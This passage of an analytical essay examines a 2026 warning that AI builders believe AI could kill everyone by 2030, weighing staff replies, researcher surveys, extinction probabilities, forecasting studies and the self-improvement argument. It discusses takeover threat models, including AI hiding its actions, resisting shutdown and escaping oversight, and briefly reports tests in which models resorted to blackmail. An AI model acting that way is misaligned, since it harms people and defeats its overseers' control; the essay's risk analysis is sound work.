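Many headlines also presented Coxon's account of what AI developers believe as his own forecast. The United Arab Emirates newspaper The National ran Bloomberg's story as *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), a title very similar to those used by South First and Open Magazine. Turkey's Harici kept the distinction with the subheading "They believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

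Coxon clearly shares the fear, so the shortened version doesn't misrepresent his views much. But it omits the part of his claim that journalists can check now by asking AI developers what they believe, and leaves a prediction about 2030 that can't be checked yet.

Most coverage kept the word "could". The clearest "will" is in the Chinese title *Will AI kill all of humanity within ten years?*, though it is less certain because it is a question. Chen's "AI Kills Us" comes with a percentage. Critics also made the claim stronger. Hamiel describes Coxon as suggesting that humanity is "on a collision course" with extinction, which is easier to ridicule than "could".

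A few outlets also misdescribed Coxon. Leong called him a safety researcher in the headline, then described his pretraining work in the article. The label makes him sound like a specialist in AI's dangers and hides what the Chinese writers found most interesting, that he had helped build the models rather than working on safety. Axios and Megyn Kelly's site called him a whistleblower, though he had exposed no secrets.

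Reports also began to describe the thread as a more formal document. Harici called it an "extensive statement", and a photo caption in The National called it a "missive". Sharma's resignation probably contributed to this. As Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reported in February, Sharma was in fact a safety researcher at Anthropic and had posted a letter on X. Someone who half-remembered both resignations could easily merge them into a story about one safety researcher who wrote a letter saying that AI could kill everyone.

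## Whether the people building AI believe it could kill everyone

Coxon's most quoted sentence is a claim about other people's beliefs. It could be true even if AI turns out to be harmless, and false even if AI is extremely dangerous. It also has several possible meanings:

- Some of the people building AI think it could kill everyone.
- Most of them think so.
- Most of them give it a substantial probability, say 10% or more.
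- Most of them expect it to happen.

A handful of named researchers can establish only the first of these.

### What AI company staff said

Within two days, at least seven current or former lab employees had publicly answered the thread. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several of their replies, and Lichtenberg quoted Joe Benton. Marks set out his views in a numbered list. The table also includes an earlier essay by Jakub Pachocki, which The Washington Times (2026) quoted.

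| Person | Role | Claim | Own probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans"; Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Above 10% within ten years |
| Samuel Marks | Leads an oversight research team at Anthropic | AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years; senior staff worry more | None given |
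| Joe Benton | Safety researcher at Anthropic | Coxon's account is "broadly accurate" | None given |
| Anna Wang | Technical staff at Anthropic, previously at Google DeepMind | Coxon's sentiment is common among Wang's peers; no viable scientific plan exists for the risks of self-improving AI | None given |
| Drake Thomas | Technical staff at Anthropic | Thomas and many colleagues are scared, and would give up their shares for a slightly better chance of survival | None given |
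| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff at OpenAI | AI could go badly in many ways, and at the current pace humanity would be lucky to avoid them all | Does not know |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026 | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone | None given |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist at OpenAI | Nobody is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising this fast | None given |

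The replies support Coxon to different degrees. Hubinger endorsed the claim about extinction directly, and was the only one who gave a probability. When Zeteo copied the posts, his reply had 40.2 million views and the Coxon post he was answering had 24.1 million, so many people probably saw the claim with a probability attached. KEYT, a Californian television station, wrongly reported his estimate as under 10%.

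Turner made a weaker claim than Coxon, writing "many researchers" instead of "the people building AI". Marks included outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction, so his claim also covers researchers who expect AI to take permanent control of humanity but leave people alive. Wang was quoting Coxon's first post, which does not mention extinction, so the sentiment Wang called common may partly have been that the companies are behaving badly.

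Wolfe wrote that he did not know his probabilities "on literal extinction". Zeteo still listed him among nine experts who, according to its headline, were warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon". Pachocki's essay is even further from Coxon's claim, because someone can think the world is unprepared for AI and that labs should be extremely cautious without believing that AI could kill everyone.

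The replies also contain little about timing. Marks's "next few years" comes closest to Coxon's deadline. Only part of Hubinger's 10% would fall before 2030. The others who replied gave no date.

Marks's remark about seniority is potentially the most important, because senior people see more of a company's plans and unreleased models. If knowing more makes people more worried, outsiders should worry more too. But many of Anthropic's founders and early employees joined because they were already worried about AI, and they are now the senior staff. The pattern Marks saw could have come from who joined first. He could also have been describing mainly his own company, although he wrote about AI developers in general.

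None of the current staff whom Axios, Lichtenberg and Zeteo quoted disagreed with Coxon, and paddo wrote that nobody senior had said he was wrong. Wolfe's uncertainty came closest to a reservation. But "the people building AI" cannot mean all of them, because some who work elsewhere disagree. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats seriously. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called talk of AI threatening humanity "complete B.S." in 2024.

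### Why the replies are not a survey

Seven replies are very weak evidence of what thousands of other employees think. Suppose a lab has 4,000 staff. If 5% of them share Coxon's view and one in 25 of those 200 people posts about it, the public sees eight posts. The public also sees eight posts if 80% share his view but only one in 400 of those 3,200 people posts. Nobody can estimate the share of staff who agree from the number of posts without knowing how likely those who agree were to post.

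People who agreed with the warning had an obvious reason to reply, since a former colleague was being accused of lying or exaggerating. People who disagreed had less to gain, and an Anthropic employee who called the danger negligible in a post would have been contradicting the chief executive and the head of alignment science in front of a frightened audience. Agreeing was also risky, because it meant criticising an employer weeks before a stock-market listing. It is hard to tell which pressure was stronger. Journalists then added a second selection effect by looking for insiders who shared the alarm.

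At least four of the seven also worked on safety. Turner wrote that thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone had been "my day job". People who take such jobs are more likely than their colleagues to believe that the danger is real. Coxon's own background is in pretraining, but one person is only slight evidence that the belief extends beyond safety staff.

In their replies, Wang, Turner and Marks each described their colleagues' views as well as their own, and together they had worked at two of the three leading labs. Such reports are better evidence of what employees believe than one person's opinion. They are less reliable than asking the colleagues directly, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, and they know their own team best.

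Two outsiders who are sceptical of the extinction claim made similar estimates of how common the belief is at AI labs. Their scepticism gave them reason to play down the belief if they thought it was rare. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, wrote that many frontier lab employees genuinely hold views like Coxon's. He was not sure they were a majority, but called them "a substantial group". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that Coxon could testify to thinking that might be common at the labs, though presumably not universal.

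Lambert also thinks that lab staff, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch, and that people there operate with "a religious energy". If he is right, their shared fear is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. But Coxon's claim about their beliefs becomes more plausible, because such a belief could spread easily in a close-knit culture.

### What surveys of researchers found

The largest survey to ask AI researchers about extinction is now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Roughly 15% of those contacted, 2,778 people, answered in autumn 2023.

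The survey put three versions of the extinction question to different, randomly chosen groups. The first group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5%, so at least half of them said 5% or more. The second group estimated the probability of this happening within 100 years, and their median was also 5%. The third group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%.

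The third answer should have been no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The researchers' numbers were evidently quite sensitive to wording, so the difference between 5% and 10% should not carry much weight.

Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave a catastrophe on this scale a probability of at least 10%. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. So most of these researchers regarded such a catastrophe as a real possibility, but very few can have expected it.

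These results may not reflect the views of Coxon's colleagues, because most people who publish at AI conferences don't work at a frontier lab. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, and no version mentioned 2030, so a researcher who answered 5% may have been thinking of a takeover in 2090. The respondents answered before agents could do days of programming or solve famous problems in mathematics. Researchers surveyed now might be more worried, or might have become used to the technology.

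*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. In the survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas tended to be the least concerned.

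Staff at frontier labs hear these arguments far more often than most researchers do, so they are probably more worried on average. But people who are already worried may be the ones who read about the arguments, so Field's result does not show that learning them makes people worried.

A small survey from 2021 came closer to asking people at the labs. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 answered. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. This is much higher than the figure in the big survey, but Bensinger asked only people who had chosen to work on the problem, and the outcome he asked about included far more than extinction.

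The evidence shows that some people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Most staff at Anthropic probably believe this, since leaders and safety staff there both say so openly, and the same is plausible of most staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Whether most would put the probability at 10% or more is unclear even for Anthropic, because only Hubinger gave a figure. Nothing suggests that most people building AI expect extinction. A better answer would require an anonymous survey asking a random sample of staff at each lab for their probability that AI kills everyone before 2030.

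Even then, the answers would need careful reading. Researchers call this kind of number p(doom), short for probability of doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who says 10% may mean little more than "I can't rule it out."

### Whether executives say less in public than in private

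Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If this means that they hide the risk, it is wrong, because several had been describing it publicly for years.

Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023 he told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Later that year Dario Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. In September 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who runs another AI developer, has given figures as high as 20%.

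The day after Coxon's thread, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee. He wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that if this happened, "most people could die". His statement is at least as blunt as anything in Coxon's thread.

A milder version of Coxon's claim holds up better. Amodei's 25% is vague. According to The Washington Times, it covered loss of human control, severe job disruption and dangerous misuse, so a listener cannot tell how much of it is the risk of extinction. Altman's language became gentler for a while, most obviously in his 2025 essay on superintelligence, *The Gentle Singularity*. In September 2026 he was warning again, but said only that handling the risks was "something that could go very wrong". An executive could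 honestly say this whether they feared human extinction or unemployment.

The July open letter is a clearer example of careful phrasing. It asked only for tools to pace AI development, but Marks, who signed it, said in his reply to Coxon that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the letter's intent. A reader would not have guessed that from the text. The signers probably toned it down so that more people, and the companies themselves, could support it.

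Private statements by people at the labs are harder to check. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios wrote that they had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months, and that these people had sounded "increasingly spooked". This independently supports Coxon, but VandeHei and Allen didn't name the people or compare what they said in private with what they said in public.

A proper test would compare what one person said in public and in private at about the same time. In a May 2015 email, which later became public through a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. His public writing that year was, if anything, more alarming than the email. But he did not yet have an AI company to protect, so the comparison is weak evidence about executives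 in 2026.

### Whether this was a preference cascade

According to paddo, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade. A preference cascade happens when many people privately hold a view but keep quiet because they think speaking up would hurt them, until a few speak up and make it safer for the rest. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why the communist governments of eastern Europe fell so suddenly in 1989.

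Ten researchers could all privately think their company is being reckless but differ in how many others must speak before they will. If the first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine, then all ten end up speaking. If the second instead needs two others to speak first, only the first speaks. The ten people's opinions about the company are the same in both cases, but an outsider would see unanimous alarm in one and a lone eccentric in the other.

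If the lab employees' replies were a preference cascade, they are good evidence of what staff thought before Coxon resigned, because people in a preference cascade already held the belief they express. The thread may have spread among the public through an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief from others.

An employee who might have hesitated to side publicly with someone who had just quit could more safely agree with the head of alignment science. The timing fits this explanation reasonably well. Wolfe posted about three hours after Hubinger and quoted Hubinger's post, not Coxon's. Turner, Marks, Wang and Thomas all posted later. Paddo also mentions two OpenAI safety staff who wrote, in a personal capacity, that the labs should slow down.

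The belief that AI could kill everyone was already fairly public. Hubinger had published the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive had already publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Nobody at Anthropic needed much courage to say that AI could be catastrophic. Axios attributes the panic to millions of people discovering a debate that researchers had been having openly for years.

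The number of people who publicly backed Coxon by name in the first two days was also small. A cascade through the labs should have brought out hundreds, and well over a thousand AI company employees had been willing to sign the July letter.

If staff were hiding anything, it was more likely their opinion of their employers. Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly, which is much riskier for an employee to endorse than a general statement about danger. Hubinger did not endorse that claim and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best". Benton and Wang came closer by endorsing Coxon's account or sentiment, but neither repeated the accusation in their own words. At most, this was a small cascade in which a few people became more willing to speak bluntly to the public.

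Few of OpenAI's staff replied, so their views are harder to interpret. The low number of replies is consistent with Coxon's claim that many people there have not absorbed the stakes. It is equally consistent with OpenAI's staff being just as frightened as Anthropic's but having no senior colleague like Hubinger to reply first.

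## What "could" and "by the end of the decade" mean

Coxon's sentence about AI killing everyone makes three claims: that AI can cause human extinction, that the chance is high enough to worry about, and that it could happen within about four years. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, lists these as separate questions, and a person can accept one claim while rejecting another. Someone might think extinction is possible but has a one-in-a-million chance, or that it is fairly likely this century but extremely unlikely before 2030.

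Possibility is the easiest of the three to defend, but it tells people the least. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, a phrase that would cover even a one-in-a-billion chance. In the same article, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, and Yann LeCun both accept that it is possible, but Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99% while LeCun thinks it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

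In ordinary speech, "could" usually means more than "possible". An engineer who says a bridge could collapse is telling people to stay off it. Coxon clearly used the word in a similar way, though he gave no probability.

"The end of the decade" most naturally means the end of 2029, although people who count decades from year one would say 2030. The probability can only rise as the deadline moves later, because a later deadline includes everything that happens before an earlier one. Anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone by 2030 must also think it could do so by 2036, but the reverse doesn't follow. A probability is therefore incomplete without a time frame. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) has no time frame in its title, but the article includes Hubinger's ten years.

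### What a personal probability is

A probability of human extinction is a personal probability, a number for how strongly someone believes it will happen. An insurer's figure that 5% of young drivers crash each year is instead a measured frequency, because the insurer has counted drivers and crashes. Nobody can count extinctions of humanity. One way to find your own probability is to imagine drawing a ball from a bag of 100. If AI killing everyone within ten years seems as likely as drawing a red ball when 10 of the balls are red, your probability is 10%.

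Personal probabilities can be tested when someone makes many forecasts. If a weather forecaster says "10% chance of rain" on 200 days and it rains on about 20 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated, and people have good reason to trust the next forecast. Extinction forecasts can't be tested this way, because nobody would be left to record a correct one, and survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance over the next ten years, another gives it 1%, and you think they are equally likely to be right. The first is giving survival a 90% chance and the second 99%. If humanity survives, your confidence in the first should fall only from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

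Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to such numbers altogether. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his dismissal of the 10% to 20% estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), Huang called predictions of destruction within a few years irresponsible.

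Hinton largely agrees about where the number comes from. He had told CNN in August that anyone giving such estimates was making "a wild guess". But no measured frequency supports a figure near zero either. If nobody can calculate the risk, Huang's confidence that it is negligible also reflects a personal probability.

### What each estimate covers

Hinton's 10% estimate has been attached to different periods. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gave his estimate as a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's thread, a BBC interviewer asked him whether there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He replied that 10% seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one, according to The News International's *Geoffrey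 Hinton's AI warning* (2026). The article itself changed this to "over a 10% probability".

The interviewer introduced the ten-year timeframe in a question, but Hinton probably accepted it. According to ifeng's *“AI godfather” Hinton: AI disaster is getting closer* (2026), he said in the same interview that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. He also said it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%, which is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody knows how to estimate it.

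If the risk is the same every year, 10% over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, and 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year. So Hinton could repeat "10%" while tripling his estimate of the annual risk. It is not clear that he did so deliberately. In October, *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) again gave Hinton's figure as 10% to 20% over "the coming decades" and reported that he was not predicting anything specific.

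Paul Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board, was more alarmed about the near future, but his main concern was an AI takeover rather than everyone's death. He opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, and that a takeover would be terrible even if they didn't. He put the risk of a takeover in 2027 at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

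Coxon had told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Christiano's 10% is the closest anyone has come to putting a probability on that. Neither was talking about everyone being dead by then.

*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This could be true even if the probability of dying that way is below 50%. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada. If a listener's chance of being killed by AI is *p*, their chance of dying of cancer is about a quarter of the remaining 1 − *p*, so AI becomes the most likely cause once *p* passes about 20%. Christiano's statement also covers accidents that kill many people but not everyone.

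| Person | Probability | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September 2026 | None given | Everyone dies | To the end of the decade |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | Everyone dies | Ten years |
| Hinton, as reported in 2025 | 10% to 20% | Extinction | Three decades |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Everyone dies | A decade, from the interviewer's question |
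| Christiano, November 2026 | About 10% | Takeover | 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "High risk" | Takeover | Three years |

Some estimates also have conditions that get lost when people repeat them. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Christiano's September warning that "most people could die" but omits his condition that humanity had first lost control of a superintelligence. It does include the more useful detail that Christiano had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and people would make it safe. A warning from someone who used to be relatively optimistic is better evidence than the same warning from someone who has always expected disaster.

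### How much of a ten-year risk falls before 2030

Converting Hubinger's estimate into a figure for Coxon's deadline requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If the risk is exactly 10% over the ten years from September 2026, and is the same each year, then the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.9, where *h* is the annual risk. This gives an *h* of about 1.05%, slightly more than 1% because the risk in each later year applies only if humanity has survived the earlier ones.

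The end of 2029 is about 3.3 years after the thread. The chance of surviving until then is 0.9895 to the power of 3.3, or 96.6%, which leaves a 3.4% chance of extinction. By the end of 2030, the chance of extinction is 4.4%.

Assuming an equal risk every year makes more sense for asteroids than for AI. Most of the AI risk could come early if labs are about to go through a dangerous transition, and humanity might be fairly safe afterward. If dangerous systems are still years away, almost all of the risk comes late. In the table, the ten-year total stays at 10% and only the timing changes.

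| Annual risk | By the end of 2029 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal every year | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Five times higher in the first three years than later | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Zero for three years, then equal | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Doubles every year | 0.1% | 0.2% |

So two people could both agree with Hubinger's 10% and still differ by a factor of more than thirty on the risk by 2030. Hubinger said more than 10%, which would raise every figure in the table. If the ten-year risk were exactly 10%, the site that reported a 10% chance by 2030 would be right only if all of that risk fell in the first four years.

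### When AI might surpass human experts

Hubinger thinks existing models carry little risk and worries about superintelligence, so the timing depends heavily on when AI overtakes the best humans, which is unsettled. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. For that to happen, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

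That report came out in February, before the summer's hacking incidents. Constantin reports that in October Hinton said people had only "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating. In November, according to Gibbs, Christiano called the previous three to six months "extremely alarming" and thought they looked roughly like what people might see shortly before something very bad happened. Neither was predicting when AI will surpass every human expert.

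Even a good forecast of that date would answer only part of the question, because the risk of extinction depends just as much on what happens after AI surpasses human experts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person gives a 20% chance that recursive self-improvement will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, and another gives 60%. If such systems would have a one-in-four chance of killing everyone before the decade ended, the first person should put extinction by that route at 5%, and the second at 15%. If that chance were one in a hundred, the answers would be 0.2% and 0.6%.

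### What forecasting studies found

The best-known attempt to forecast extinction systematically is a tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, four years ago, and reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). It included 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

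Both figures are far below Hubinger's. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, 3% is about 0.04% a year. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is 1% a year, more than 25 times as high.

A smaller study by Rosenberg and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But when the researchers asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The broader question explains part of this convergence, but much of the disagreement was apparently about how soon AI could do such damage, which is also the weakest part of Coxon's claim.

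The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the early forecasts in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Across all the questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the others.

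The superforecasters' low estimate should now get less weight than it did in 2022, because they expected much slower progress. Their mistake doesn't show that the true probability is high, since forecasters who were wrong about AI in mathematics competitions could still be right that humanity is hard to kill. Superforecasters also earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two and have some historical pattern, such as elections and wars, so their record may not carry over to extinction.

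### Objections to putting a date on extinction

Edwar Davila Montenegro, a physicist and science communicator, argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026) that putting a date on a warning adds a claim that needs its own evidence. He points out that someone can expect dangerous capabilities by 2030 without expecting that developers will deploy them, or that they will defeat safeguards and eliminate humanity by then. Each of these steps needs an argument. A credible forecast should also state its assumptions and what observations would change it.

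He applies this to the evidence people often cite. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated companies, and under some conditions they resorted to blackmail. The test shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in real use, because the designers deliberately restricted the harmless options. The research group METR measures how long human experts take to do software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. A rise in that measure is relevant to a forecast, but it doesn't show how a catastrophe would happen.

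Davila Montenegro also warns against guessing a probability for each step and multiplying, because the steps may be linked. If each of his four steps has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is about 6%. But suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out vastly more capable than the people defending against it, and that each step has a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of all four is now about 33%. Treating a long chain of linked steps as independent can therefore make a disaster look much less likely than it is.

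His objection applies more to the headlines than to the thread. He acknowledges that Coxon's wording was conditional, and he objects to what happens when others repeat such a warning as a predicted date. But Coxon did choose to include a deadline, and the only reason he gave for it was the speed of recent progress.

Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the people giving warnings have not said what the risk is. Benthall starts from a standard formula, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. For a flood, the hazard is the chance that the river rises, the exposure is the value of the houses beside it, and the vulnerability is the share of that value the water would destroy. With a 2% annual chance of flooding, £10 million of houses and 30% damage, the expected loss is £60,000 a year.

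For extinction, the exposure is clear enough, since it is every human life, but Benthall argues that the hazard and the vulnerability are not. He considers "AI" too vague to be a hazard. If AI helps someone make a supervirus, the direct hazard is the virus, and how vulnerable people are to it is a question for epidemiologists. He adds that if such a virus is feasible, someone would presumably invent it eventually without AI, so AI mostly makes it arrive sooner. In his view, governments should be investing in public health anyway.

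This is a good argument about viruses, and it shows how little a pretraining researcher can say about some of the steps. But bringing the date forward could matter enormously if vaccines and international rules take ten years to prepare. The formula also fits a deliberate opponent badly because an AI system trying to take control, unlike a flood, might look for whichever vulnerability people had neglected. Benthall treats domination by AI as a separate problem and says that other kinds of scientist need to study it too, especially how people could resist.

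### Whether a small probability is enough

Many people who accept these objections still think the warning justifies action. According to Constantin, Hinton told the Guardian that if you heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus". The general argument is to multiply the probability of a loss by its size. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 30 million, not counting anyone not yet born. On this reasoning, extinction doesn't have to be shown to be likely to justify spending a lot to prevent it.

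The objection is that the same argument would justify obeying anyone who makes an extravagant enough claim. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and instead offers his victim an astronomically large reward for handing over his wallet. However small the chance that the mugger is honest, he can name a reward so big that multiplying it by that chance makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

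The multiplication can also favour the opposite action. A ban on improving AI could do much more harm than staying off a bus, because it might delay a cure for cancer or leave the lead to a developer who ignored the ban. Huang thinks even talking about extinction does harm, because it could scare young people away from going to college.

Bostrom's problem is serious for probabilities like one in a trillion, which nobody can tell apart from zero. It is much less serious at 1%, since people routinely buy insurance and wear seat belts against smaller risks. It is harder to know how much a particular measure would reduce the risk. If the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 were 4.4%, a ban that lowered it to 3.4% would save 80 million lives in expectation, but a ban that only moved the work to another country might save none. Davila Montenegro accepts that a credible mechanism can justify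 precautions, such as independent evaluation and restrictions on what AI systems may do, before anyone has a precise probability. He also wants people to test whether the precautions work.

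## How self-improving AI is supposed to lead to extinction

In his thread, Coxon warned that companies racing to build self-improving AI could end up killing everyone, but he said little about how. Others who share his fear have tried to explain it. Marcus presumes that Coxon relies on something like the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The full argument has roughly six steps.

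| Step | What Coxon said | What others have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does most AI research | Labs are racing towards this | Evidence of how far it has gone |
| 2. Progress speeds up | It is already speeding up | A reason why bottlenecks won't stop it |
| 3. AI surpasses people at hacking, research and gaining resources | It will do so "soon" | Evidence that current methods can get there |
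| 4. AI pursues goals nobody intended, and oversight fails | Nobody rigorously understands its mind; it could refuse commands | A reason why its goals would be dangerous |
| 5. AI gains power that people cannot take back | It will "acquire real power and resources" | A route from computers to lasting control |
| 6. Everyone dies | AI's builders believe this could happen | A means and a reason |

The argument is about systems that don't exist yet. By December 2026 there was good evidence for parts of the first four steps, but very little for the last two.

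### AI that does AI research

The idea of recursive self-improvement dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every such task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". According to a CNN post quoted in The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026), Coxon found this prospect the "most scary".

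AI can do more and more of the research without causing an explosion. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to halve the computing power it needs to train a given model. Its better models make research *s* times faster, but the lab has used up the easiest ideas, so the next halving takes *d* times as much research and 12 × *d*/*s* months.

If *s* is 2 and *d* is 1.5, the second halving takes 9 months and the third less than 7. After about 45 months, the lab has completed ten halvings and needs roughly a thousandth of the original computing power. If *s* is only 1.2, the second halving takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows even though AI is helping. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well enough to say which case applies.

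Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026). In the third quarter, engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so the increase is probably more informative than the exact share.

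Writing 45 times as much code doesn't make research 45 times faster. If coding used to take half of a project and running and interpreting experiments took the other half, then coding 45 times faster cuts the total time to 0.5 + 0.5/45, or 51% of what it was, which makes the project slightly less than twice as fast. The time spent on experiments depends on how many chips the lab has and how well it chooses its experiments.

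Language models are still poor at that kind of choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) repeated the test and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

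Outsiders can check only some of this. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to a lot of internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

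METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's best tests could no longer settle whether they had, because models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

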